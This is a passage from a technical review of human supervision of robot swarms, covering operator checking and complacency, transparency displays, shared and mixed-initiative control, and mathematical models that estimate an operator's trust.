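| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 10 |
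| Share the operator checks | One half | One tenth |
| Errors caught | 20 | 1 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 9 |
| Correct rejection rate | 50% | 10% |

With the better swarm, the operator misses 9 errors instead of 20 and makes only 10 checks instead of 50. Yet this operator looks far more complacent, because their correct rejection rate is 10% instead of 50%. Even if they stopped checking altogether, they would miss 10 errors, half as many as with the worse swarm.

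The operator also has less reason to check the 90% swarm, where they find an error every ten checks on average, compared with every two and a half for the 60% swarm. A check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm from missing it outweighs the effort of checking. For the better swarm, the harm from a missed error therefore has to be at least ten times as great as that effort, compared with two and a half times for the worse one. If missed errors are that harmful, the operator should go on checking half the outputs, which would take 40 more checks but leave only 5 errors missed.

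The 9 misses can still do more damage than the 20 if each one is more than about 2.2 times as harmful (20 divided by 9). They might be more harmful because engineers tend to remove the common and obvious faults first, so the remaining errors may come from unusual conditions that nobody has prepared for. The errors may also cluster. If 20 false "all clear" reports are scattered across a search area, later passes may fill the small gaps they leave, but 9 in the same ravine could leave a whole party of walkers undiscovered.

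Success can also change how people use the swarm. If a commander responds by giving the 90% swarm three times as many areas to search, the same habits produce 27 misses instead of 9. Rescue teams may also drop their own second search once the swarm has a good reputation. Errors that the second search might have caught would then affect the outcome.

Transparency could help by directing the operator's checks towards the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the display shows when robots that sensed the same target disagree, and they disagree on 60% of wrong outputs but only 10% of right ones. With the 90% reliable swarm, the operator sees disagreement on 15 of 100 outputs, 6 of them wrong. Checking those 15 catches 6 of the 10 errors, whereas ten random checks caught only 1.

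The record still matters, because the same sign of disagreement can indicate a different chance of error in another swarm. With the 60% reliable swarm, the operator would see disagreement on 30 outputs, and 24 of those would be wrong. An output with disagreement is therefore 80% likely to be wrong in this swarm, compared with 40% in the other. The operator needs the display to see which outputs are in doubt, and the record to judge how likely those outputs are to be wrong.

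### What an operator can see of a swarm

The word "transparency" covers several kinds of information. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and predictability in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*. The widely used Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model has three levels. A display at the lowest level shows the automation's plans and current actions. The next level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds its predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are.

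These levels are easier to apply to a single adviser than to a flock. An interface can list a route planner's reasons for choosing a route. A flock, however, may turn north because a few robots at its edge avoided an obstacle and their neighbours aligned with them. Each robot's turn can be explained, but the group has no reason of its own for heading north. For many swarms, an accurate explanation of the group's behaviour is therefore a history of local interactions, which is hard to fit on a screen and even harder to read during a mission.

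*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes mission-planning software that applies readable rules to uncertain information and explains each recommendation in plain language. An operator could learn from these explanations why the software recommends a mission, but not why the drones later bunch up over a river.

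A display with micro-level transparency shows every robot, usually as a circle with a line for its heading and perhaps with colours for its status. This lets an operator find a robot that has stopped or wandered off. A macro-level display summarises the group, for example with an ellipse around it, an arrow for its general direction or a heat map of where it has searched. It can also show how many robots still work. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports that people's intentions to rely on a swarm fell as more robots failed, even when the analysis controlled for the number of targets found.

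Either kind of display can include predictions. An interface may show each robot's expected position 20 seconds ahead, as in the 2012 experiment on neglect benevolence, or a ring around the swarm that stretches in the direction more of its robots favour. Prediction suits swarms especially well, because an operator who sees that a disordered group is about to line up has a reason not to intervene.

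*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the literal approach with a summary. A single operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones each, over about two square kilometres of city. Each group behaved like bees looking for a new nest. Its members explored sites within 500 metres of their base and reported back on how good each one was. Once 30% of the group favoured a site, the group could settle on it and move its base there. It then repeated the process. The operator tried to steer each group to the best site and to stop two groups from moving to the same one.

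The summary display led to better joint performance than the display of individual drones. It also narrowed the differences between more and less able operators, which is useful for an organisation that can't choose its operators freely. The individual display put 800 symbols on the screen, and an operator who spent half a second on each would need almost seven minutes to look at them all once.

Summary displays are not always better than displays of individual robots. Roundtree and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators did worse with summaries when guiding a swarm to a goal while keeping it away from certain areas. This is probably because an ellipse hides the few robots straying towards the edge. Other experiments found that summaries worked as well or better when people had to recognise a swarm's structure or when the radio link could carry little data. The right display depends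 on whether the operator's next decision concerns the whole swarm or a few robots.

In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) report a similar division from their earlier research. People preferred heat maps for large swarms, urgent tasks and following the progress of a search, but preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) choose a display more systematically. They first analysed the operator's goals to decide what information a search task requires, then used ten design principles from the literature to build a tablet interface for it.

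### What a closer look costs

Information takes time to request and attention to read. Abioye and colleagues measured both in an online experiment with 120 participants. Each participant directed a small simulated swarm of drones over a park in Southampton. The drones sent blurry aerial pictures, and the participant had to decide whether each showed a casualty or a decoy such as an animal or a tree. In a pilot test, nine people classified only 64% of the pictures correctly.

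One group had to decide from the blurry pictures, while the other could send a spare drone back for a sharper one and wait for it to return. Everyone completed two eight-minute sessions, an easier one with 8 pictures to find and a busier one with 12.

| | Blurry pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
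| Real casualties dismissed as decoys | 83 | 49 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

The option to request sharper pictures made people more accurate, but they worked more slowly and reported a heavier workload. They used it for 47% of the pictures they classified. They were right about 86% of the pictures they judged without requesting a sharper version, compared with 73% for the group that never had the option, probably because they requested sharper versions of the pictures they found hardest. Such selective checking could make transparency worth the extra time and workload.

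However, this group still made serious errors after a closer look. They had seen the sharper picture for 31 of the 49 casualties they dismissed. The count of dismissed casualties also leaves out those that participants did not get to. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of all real casualties they correctly identified. Sharper pictures made a report of a casualty more likely to be true, but the time they took seems to have offset the benefit for finding people.

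Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed similarly overall, but this depends on their combined score, which gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. That weighting may suit a wide search with many rescue teams waiting. If only one team is available and each false report sends it an hour in the wrong direction, accuracy should count for much more.

The rise in trust is also hard to interpret as better calibration. Participants trusted the swarm more when they could ask for sharper pictures, although the drones searched no better. A swarm that can fetch a better picture is more useful, so some increase may be justified, but the experiment can't show how much. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

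The busier session had no significant effect on trust or reported workload, but it involved only four more pictures in eight minutes, a small difference compared with a real emergency. In field studies that *GURU* (2026) cites, one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but that person's workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

### Does transparency keep people checking?

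If the argument for transparency is right, an operator who can see the automation's reasoning will keep catching errors even when the automation has a good record. Accurate decisions on average are not enough to show this. The most direct recent tests used single vehicles instead of swarms, and most of them don't support the prediction.

Gegoff and colleagues had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Software called the Recommender advised which to send, based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. It sometimes left out a hazard, such as a storm, or miscalculated the hazard's effect. The Recommender was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others. The medium-transparency display compared the vehicles' final scores, while the high-transparency display also showed which hazards had affected each score and by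 how much.

Participants had to choose the right vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, which made it harder to score well by guessing. With medium transparency, those with the less reliable Recommender made significantly fewer fully correct acceptances than those with the more reliable one, but this difference disappeared with high transparency. Seeing the calculation evidently helped people recognise good advice from a source that was often wrong.

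High transparency did much less to help participants recognise bad advice from the more reliable Recommender. In the high-transparency groups, participants rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable Recommender but only 65% from the 90% reliable one. With medium transparency and high reliability the figure was 67%, so the extra detail made practically no difference. The evidence for the fall from 76% to 65% is moderate, because it comes from a planned comparison and the overall test for an interaction was not significant. Each participant also had at most 12 chances to reject bad advice from the more reliable Recommender.

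Participants with the more reliable Recommender looked more complacent but probably let fewer errors through. If the 65% reliable Recommender had given 35 wrong recommendations in 100, participants who rejected 76% of them would have accepted about 8. If the 90% reliable Recommender had given 10, participants who rejected 65% of them would have accepted 3 or 4. The true numbers were lower, because the Recommender sometimes used wrong information and still picked the right vehicle.

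The same weakness appeared in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In that study, 131 students completed 200 similar missions with a 75% reliable Recommender. Higher transparency improved their ability to tell good advice from bad, sped up their decisions, reduced their workload and raised their trust. Nearly all the benefit came from accepting more correct advice. The students did not reject more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

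For half of the students, the Recommender also labelled each piece of advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students rejected more wrong advice when the label showed lower confidence, but they also rejected more correct advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit. A swarm's interface could show a similar measure of confidence, such as the share of robots that agree, but this result suggests that it might make operators more cautious without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

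If people ignore detail because it is always there, letting them ask for it might make them use it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. On average, participants asked for the detailed display on only 41% of missions, although asking caused no delay. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they found difficult, but not significantly more often when a wrong choice carried a larger financial penalty. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, and in the first experiment it increased their workload.

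*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes software that told participants to take their time and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. These instructions did not improve accuracy, but higher transparency did.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the additional information from the recommendation. Participants were better at judging whether the information was accurate when the software did not also tell them which vehicle to choose. The recommendation may discourage scrutiny because people can accept it without working through the evidence. However, participants chose the vehicle faster and more accurately when they had the recommendation, so removing it is not a solution. A designer might instead show the evidence first and the recommendation a few seconds later, but these experiments did not test that.

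Explanations can also restore trust that an operator has lost. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a single robot that declined to give them immediate help. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when it did. This suggests that explaining a swarm's delay may not prevent the initial loss of trust but might stop it from lasting. Whether the recovery is desirable depends on whether the robot had a good reason to refuse.

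The vehicle experiments are a limited guide to swarm design because the map showed participants every hazard, so they could check the Recommender's calculation against the facts and find its mistake. A swarm's supervisor often knows only what the robots report about the area. Transparency can then expose disagreement between robots or a corner that none of them has visited, but not a mistake that they all share. If every robot's software misclassifies warm rocks as people, the display will show the robots in agreement. To catch that error, the operator has to examine the evidence for themselves, as the participants in Southampton's simulated park did when they sent a drone back for a sharper picture.

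## How much control the operator should keep

An operator who spots a swarm's mistake can correct it only if the swarm's level of autonomy gives them the authority to step in. Under manual control, the operator chooses where the swarm goes, and the robots only stay together and avoid obstacles. A fully autonomous swarm also chooses its own route. Mixed-initiative control is between the two and lets either the operator or the system switch who directs the swarm.

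Hussein and Abbass distinguish a swarm's autonomy, which is the freedom it has, from its automation, which is what it can do without help. If a swarm has more freedom than ability, it will make mistakes that nobody corrects. If it has less freedom than its ability allows, the operator spends time on work the robots could have done. The right level of autonomy also depends on how well the operator would do the same task.

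### Where operators help and where they get in the way

One reason to keep the operator in charge is that people cope better than simple robots with unfamiliar and changing surroundings. Another, Hussein and Abbass warn, is that operators who only watch tend to lose track of the situation, which leaves them less able to take over when something fails. In the long run, they may also lose the necessary skills.

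Advocates of full autonomy can answer that constant control overloads people and that many interventions are unnecessary or harmful. They seem to be right about open terrain. In *Human Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) had 32 people control simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. Simple autonomous swarms outperformed the operators in open environments, but the operators adapted better to environments with obstacles.

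Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, studied when human influence stops helping a swarm. Their simulated swarm could spread out on its own to search for targets, or the operator could send robots to chosen points. In environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, the swarm needed some human influence, but beyond a certain point its performance fell as influence increased. Neglect benevolence would produce this pattern, since a new command disturbs robots that are still settling. But operators chose how often to step in, so part of the pattern may arise because they gave more commands when a search was already going badly.

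Tests with real robots suggest that an operator may rarely be needed. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues compared six pairs of half-hour search missions on outdoor courses. In one mission of each pair, an expert operator could direct a small team of ground robots, and in the other the robots explored by themselves. The directed teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects and the autonomous teams found 81. Seven of the nine extra objects came from one pair of missions, in which the autonomous robots got stuck at a narrow gap left by an obstacle, while the operator got the other team through. In the other five pairs, the directed teams found 76 objects and the autonomous teams found 74.

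Each of these robots could explore alone, so they were a team rather than a swarm. Only two operators took part, and both had led about 50 earlier missions with the system. The operators hardly ever steered a robot by hand. For 70% of the mission time, they let the robots navigate on their own and influenced them by assigning tasks or marking areas to search first.

Less experienced people may use their authority less well. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, and their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered. The five experienced operators waited longer and got better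 results, though in one tunnel the robot did better without human help. Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, so an operator's wish to take over is a poor guide to whether they should.

### Sharing control

The best level of autonomy may change during a mission, and Hussein and Abbass describe three ways to decide when to switch. In an *adaptable* system, the operator decides, which adds to their work, often when they are already busy. An *adaptive* system switches automatically, which reduces both the operator's work and their authority. In a *mixed-initiative* system, both the operator and the system can decide, so the designer has to specify what happens when their decisions conflict.

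In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), operators drove a single simulated robot by hand or let it navigate by itself. They performed better and reported less workload when both they and the system could switch modes than when only they could. But the operator and the system sometimes conflicted over control, and this was the main factor affecting the results. The experiment also supported an earlier finding that operators switch modes for reasons other than performance.

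### Trust at three levels of autonomy

In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how these arrangements affect trust in a swarm. Twenty people with no experience of swarm control supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets in an area 200 metres square. Each person completed three five-minute trials at each of three levels of autonomy.

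In the manual trials, participants set the swarm's heading by drawing a line on the screen. The robots could avoid obstacles but could not get out of a dead end without a new heading. In the autonomous trials, a search algorithm set the headings and participants could only watch. The algorithm was guaranteed to cover the whole area eventually, but it ran for only five minutes.

The mixed-initiative trials began with the autonomous search, and participants could take over or hand back control whenever they liked. The system showed a warning if the swarm had found three or fewer targets in the last 15 seconds. If performance stayed poor for another 10 seconds, the system recommended switching modes and started a 10-second countdown. If the participant had not switched by the end of the countdown, the system did so, but the participant could immediately switch back.

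Participants rated their trust on a slider from −10 (strongly distrust) to +10 (strongly trust). The software prompted them for a rating every 30 seconds, and they could change it at any other time.

| | Manual | Mixed-initiative | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust rating | 5.09 | 4.01 | 2.57 |
| Targets found, out of 100 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Correlation between trust and performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

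In questionnaires after each trial, participants reported the lowest workload under full autonomy. Nam and colleagues conclude that mixed-initiative control balances trust against workload with little loss of performance.

Their figures give little sign that the switching itself helped. Participants in the mixed-initiative trials used the autonomous search 38% of the time. If they had switched at random but kept the same split, they would have been expected to find roughly 0.62 × 74.3 + 0.38 × 55.6 = 67 targets, and they found 66. This comparison is rough, because targets become harder to find as fewer remain. Still, a good switching rule should beat the average of the two modes by using each where it works best.

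### Losing control or finding fewer targets

Participants trusted the autonomous swarm least, and Nam and colleagues think it likely that they disliked being excluded from the decisions. But the autonomous swarm also found 25% fewer targets than the manual one, so participants may have been right to trust it less. Average trust fell roughly in proportion to performance, by about 0.14 points for each target lost between manual and mixed-initiative control and 0.13 between mixed-initiative control and full autonomy. Performance alone could therefore explain the differences in trust, although three averages can follow this pattern by chance.

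The correlations within each level fit this explanation less well. If people based their trust on results, their ratings should have risen and fallen with the swarm's performance, but they barely did. The highest correlation, 0.14, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in trust.

The correlation was highest in the trials in which people only watched. Nam and colleagues suggest that a lighter workload left participants free to notice how well the swarm was doing, though they point out that earlier research had found that more automation made people less aware. A simpler possibility is that the results reflect the swarm alone only under full autonomy. Under manual control, poor results may be the operator's own fault for sending the swarm to an empty corner, so they give the operator little reason to trust the robots less.

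The supporting evidence from the mixed-initiative trials is weak. The correlation between trust and performance was 0.27 during autonomous search, which was statistically significant, and 0.12 during manual search, which was not. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from about 57 trial averages. With so few, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The best evidence that control itself matters is that trust in the mixed-initiative trials differed little between manual search, where it averaged 4.06, and autonomous search, where it averaged 3.71. The gap between the fully manual and fully autonomous trials was 2.5 points. Nam and colleagues infer that people did not mind the autonomous search as long as they could take over. That may be true, but participants also had less exposure to poor autonomous search, because the system recommended a switch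 whenever the autonomous search did badly. In addition, if participants left the slider alone after a switch, their old rating carried over into the new mode.

The questionnaires after each trial also suggest that trust depended on more than the swarm's performance. Compared with participants' general trust in automation beforehand, trust fell at all three levels, but it fell least after the mixed-initiative trials, even though the manual swarm found eight more targets. However, Nam and colleagues report a significant difference here only between mixed-initiative and full autonomy, and the statistics imply that the analysis included just 15 of the 20 participants.

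People can prefer direct control even when automation does better. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), Yadav, Jörg and Jain had 24 people use a simulated robot sheepdog in virtual reality to herd a flock of 25 into a pen. Participants either drove the robot with a joystick or gave it commands such as "drive", which it carried out by itself. They penned an average of 20 animals with commands and 10 with the joystick, and reported less workload with commands. But 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and one explained that they liked to have control at all times. Yadav and colleagues did not measure trust, and someone may prefer to steer a robot even if they trust it. Participants also stayed in charge in both conditions, so none of them experienced full autonomy.

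Giving up control does not always reduce trust. The two expert operators in the outdoor search missions reported more trust in their robots after watching them work without direction. Those robots performed nearly as well on their own, unlike Nam and colleagues' autonomous swarm.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording people's manual trials and showing them to other participants as the work of an autonomous swarm. The viewers would see the same movements and number of targets but would have no control. If they trusted the swarm less than the people who had steered it did, lack of control would be a plausible reason. If not, the lower trust in 2018 probably reflected the weaker search algorithm.

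### Trust when the operator steps in

Nam and colleagues also compared trust at different moments within a trial. In the manual trials, trust averaged 4.79 when participants were intervening and 5.11 the rest of the time. In the mixed-initiative trials, the averages were 3.45 and 4.04. Participants counted as intervening only when they drew a short line on the screen, which a classifier from an earlier experiment treated as a correction of the swarm's behaviour. The classifier treated a long line as a move to a better area, so the rest of the time includes long commands as well as periods without commands.

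The statistical test makes these small differences look far more certain than they are. The software recorded each participant's trust 60 times a second, which gives 18,001 records per trial and 1,080,060 for the 60 manual trials. The test treated every record as an independent observation, which is why it has 1,080,058 degrees of freedom. The records were not independent, because a participant who left the slider alone for 30 seconds produced 1,800 copies of a single rating.

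The reported test statistic for the manual trials is t = 25.98, where about 2 is normally enough for significance. If each trial supplied only ten independent ratings, one for each prompt, the number of observations would shrink by a factor of 1,800 and t by the square root of that, about 42, to roughly 0.6. For t to reach 2, each participant would have had to supply more than 100 independent ratings per trial, or one every three seconds.

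Nam and colleagues defend the test by reporting that the intraclass correlation, a measure of how much records from the same group resemble each other, was below 0.02 in almost all cases. But a low intraclass correlation doesn't show that each record is independent of the one a sixtieth of a second earlier. They also report identical t values for trust and for targets found, at both levels of autonomy, which looks like a copying error.

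A better analysis would calculate each person's average trust during interventions and at other times, then compare the 20 pairs of averages. People may well trust a swarm less when they correct it, but the study's test can't establish that. Even if the difference is real, a third of a point on a 20-point scale is too small to help a designer much.

The gap was larger when the control mode switched. Trust averaged 1.86 when participants made the switch and 3.95 when the system did. This test used individual switches as data points, so its 1,045 degrees of freedom are more reasonable, but it still treats switches by the same person as independent.

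Participants almost never switched modes unless the system had recommended it, so low trust alone rarely led them to switch. People with lower trust overall did not switch more often. Low trust may have influenced whether participants acted at once or let the countdown run out.

Participants went along with 99% of the recommendations. This presumably includes the times when they let the countdown finish and the system switched for them, since the system made about five switches for every six or seven by the participant. The system based its advice on a crude rule about the last 15 seconds, so agreeing with it so often may itself be a form of overtrust.

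### Better rules for handing over

A system that predicts when a person can help might do better than one that reacts whenever progress slows. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to work. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the objects it had detected.

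| | No alerts | Alerts from a fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 19% more ground than with no alerts, and participants reported the least workload. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A better division of labour can therefore improve results without making people trust the robot more, at least within a ten-minute session. The method has not yet been tested on a swarm, where slow progress may only mean that the robots are still settling.

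*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a method that estimates from past interventions how likely the operator is to override the automation, then calculates when human intervention is worth its cost. In a test of keeping a single drone at the right altitude, the method achieved a lower cost than leaving either the human or the automation in control throughout.

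Operators may also need time to get used to shared control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had ten people use mixed-initiative control of a simulated robot for five identical trials, while ten others used a version in which only the operator could switch control modes. Trust grew over the trials, especially with mixed-initiative control. Nam and colleagues' participants had only three short trials at each level, so their ratings may reflect first impressions more than how a trained operator would feel.

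Yadav and colleagues asked their 24 participants to describe an ideal way of controlling the sheepdog, and 14 suggested combining commands with direct steering. The robot would do the routine herding, and the person could take over when, for example, the flock split.

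## Mathematical models that estimate an operator's trust

If a system that shares control of a swarm could detect that the operator's trust was falling, it could respond, for example by explaining what the robots are doing or offering to hand over control. Frequently asking operators about their trust interrupts the task, and they may answer carelessly. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated drone. Every five to ten seconds, an icon and a vibrating gamepad prompted them to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several participants said afterwards that they had pressed buttons hastily and remembered pressing the wrong ones.

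A questionnaire at the end avoids the interruptions but gives only a "snapshot" of trust (Guo and Yang, 2020, *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*).

Researchers can also estimate an operator's trust from data the computer already records, such as the operator's commands and the swarm's progress. They first collect trust ratings from the operator and fit a model to them, then test whether the model can predict that person's later ratings. *When To Seek Help* (2024) argues that a robot needs such a model to plan its own behaviour, because trust affects what its supervisor will do.

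Each model represents trust as a hidden number that changes over time. The models differ in what makes the number change and in what evidence they use to estimate it.

### A Bayesian network for one robot

Swarm researchers have compared their models with one that Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015 for a person supervising a single robot. The 2015 model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to describe how quantities affect one another from one moment to the next.

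The network divides time into windows, typically of three seconds. For each window it takes as input the robot's performance, p, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how often the robot's software fails to produce a steering command. It also records whether the person intervened and whether they had an outside reason to, such as a new target. If the person reported a gain or loss of trust, or gave a full trust rating, the network uses that too.

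Performance moves trust up or down according to a simple rule:

expected trust = previous trust + b + w₁p + w₂(p − previous p).

The network learns b, w₁ and w₂ separately for each person. For one participant, Xu obtained b = −0.0089, w₁ = 0.0153 and w₂ = 0.0029 on a trust scale from 0 to 1. While the robot works well, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 in each three-second window. When the robot first fails, trust drops by 0.0118, then by 0.0089 in each further window until the robot recovers.

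The network then checks this forecast against what the person does. For the same participant, the probability of intervening in a given window is

S(131.2 − 157.1t − 9887Δt + 83.84e), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

In this formula, t is trust, Δt is its latest change, and e is 1 if the person had an outside reason to intervene and 0 otherwise (the e inside S is the mathematical constant). With no outside reason, the probability is 99.6% if trust is steady at 0.80 and about 0.004% if it is steady at 0.90.

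Suppose the network assigns equal probability to trust levels of 0.80 and 0.90, and the person then intervenes. The intervention makes 0.90 very unlikely. But if the person had just received a new target, they would almost certainly have intervened at either level, so the intervention would provide almost no evidence about trust. The real network does the same calculation for 300 possible trust levels, and two separate levels can both come out as likely.

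This reasoning works only if the model accounts for other reasons people intervene or don't. Someone may notice a failure and do nothing because they are busy. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) therefore models trust together with the supervisor's engagement in a second task. The supervisor tracks a target on a screen while overseeing one robot that collects objects.

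Xu tested the network on 21 participants, most of them experienced with robots, who supervised the drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Each completed ten sessions. Xu trained the network on the first five and used it to predict the trust ratings participants gave after the other five. Xu measured accuracy by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and reported trust, which gives large misses extra weight.

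The network's error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. A much simpler regression, fitted to all participants together, had an error of 0.14, although it used a measure of performance that a robot would not normally have during a mission. The network's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, but with five test ratings per person, even a good model would often fail to reach significance.

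Xu's data also suggest that a model should be tailored to each operator. Participants' identity and how often they intervened both strongly predicted their trust ratings. The robot's failures had a weaker association with the ratings that was not statistically significant. When participants repeated a scenario, they intervened about as often as before but gave different trust ratings, so a model also needs some memory of past events.

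### Learning trust from the operator's choices

A model that infers trust from visible failures and operators' interventions is less reliable for swarms, because operators can't easily tell how well a swarm is doing and may give a new command only because they have changed their plan. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) therefore based the model in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on features of the swarm that operators can see.

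Two of these features are heading variance, which is how much the robots' directions differ, and convex hull area, which is the area the group spans. Both are low for a tight flock heading east and high for a disordered group spread around a building.

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward R for being in each state. The value V of a state s combines its immediate reward with the value of what is likely to follow:

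V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum selects the action with the highest expected total reward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what somebody did and looks for rewards that would make those actions sensible, whereas an engineer would usually choose the rewards and have a computer work out the best actions. If an operator leaves a tight flock alone but keeps correcting a scattered one, the algorithm will assign a higher reward to the tight flock. Nam and colleagues use what the algorithm has learned about an operator to predict that operator's trust from the swarm's features. Their 2017 version learned from a single demonstration.

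*Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to manual, mixed-initiative and autonomous control, using a different version of the model for each. These versions reduced the prediction error of an existing model by up to 39.6%, 36.5% and 28.8% respectively.

Preferring a tight flock is not the same as trusting it, however. An operator may correct a scattered swarm because it is searching too slowly, while fully expecting it to regroup. The algorithm would still learn that the operator values scattered states less. More than one set of rewards can also explain the same choices. Equal rewards for every state, for example, would fit any record, because every action would be equally sensible. The algorithm therefore needs another principle to choose among the explanations. Under full autonomy, the operator gives no steering commands for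 it to learn from.

According to Li, the best version distinguished only two levels of heading variance and five of convex hull area, which gives ten combinations. Another limitation is that a Markov model bases its predictions on the present state alone. Unless that state includes some record of earlier events, the model makes the same prediction for an operator who has watched the swarm scatter three times as for one who is seeing it scatter for the first time.

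### A Kalman filter with a delay

Li's model updates its estimate of trust every second. It uses a Kalman filter, a method long used to track objects such as aircraft from noisy measurements. To track an aircraft, the filter predicts its current position, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the latest radar reading. The more reliable the reading is compared with the prediction, the further the filter moves it.

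Li adapted this idea from Thomas Sheridan, a researcher on human control of machines. Sheridan proposed that an operator who acts on a swarm immediately forms an expectation about the result, then revises their trust some time later when they see what happened. The filter's prediction step represents the expectation, and its correction step represents the later check.

The prediction step is

x⁻ = x + Bu and P⁻ = P + Q.

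Here x is the estimated trust, from 0 to 1, and P is its variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The minus sign marks values that the filter has predicted but not yet corrected. The inputs u count three kinds of event in the previous second: control mode switches by the operator, control mode switches by the system, and short steering commands that an earlier classifier treated as signs of dissatisfaction. The coefficients B set how much each event changes the predicted trust. If none of these events occurs, the predicted trust stays the same, but its variance grows by Q.

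The correction step is

K = P⁻C / (C²P⁻ + R), x = x⁻ + K(z − Cx⁻) and P = (1 − KC)P⁻.

These equations are for one displayed feature, but the model uses three, which are the number of targets found, heading variance and convex hull area. For heading variance and convex hull area, z is 1 if the feature increased during a second, −1 if it decreased and 0 if it stayed the same. For targets, z shows whether the swarm found any more. C links the feature to trust, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. The gain K determines how much of the difference between the actual and expected display goes into the new trust estimate.

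The filter uses the value of z from several seconds earlier, because an operator needs time to take in what a swarm is doing. If the delay is ten seconds and an operator corrects the swarm at second 40, the filter lowers its estimate of trust almost at once, but it doesn't use what the display showed at second 40 until second 50.

Li fitted a separate model to each of the 20 participants at each level of autonomy in the 2018 experiment on swarm control. Li used each person's first two five-minute trials to fit the model, then used it to predict their trust in the third. Testing every combination of coefficients and delays would have taken about 200 million runs per model. Li instead varied one parameter at a time and held the others at the middle of their ranges, which takes just over 100 runs. Li acknowledges that this shortcut can miss good combinations. It also assumes that the best value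 of each parameter does not depend on the others.

Li is also inconsistent about what a change of control mode means. Li first argues that an operator's trust falls when they take over from the autonomous search, but then assigns signs to the two directions of switching that imply the opposite, apparently by mistake.

### One update with numbers

An illustrative calculation with Li's values, Q = 0.001 and R = 1, shows how little a single look at the display changes the estimate. Suppose the filter estimates an operator's trust at 0.60 with a variance of 0.010. The operator then issues a corrective command, which for this person has an effect of −0.05. The prediction step gives

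x⁻ = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and P⁻ = 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011.

The delayed display shows that the robots' headings have become more varied, so z = 1. For this operator C = −0.05, meaning that disorder goes with lower trust. Then

K = (0.011 × −0.05) / (0.0025 × 0.011 + 1) ≈ −0.00055,

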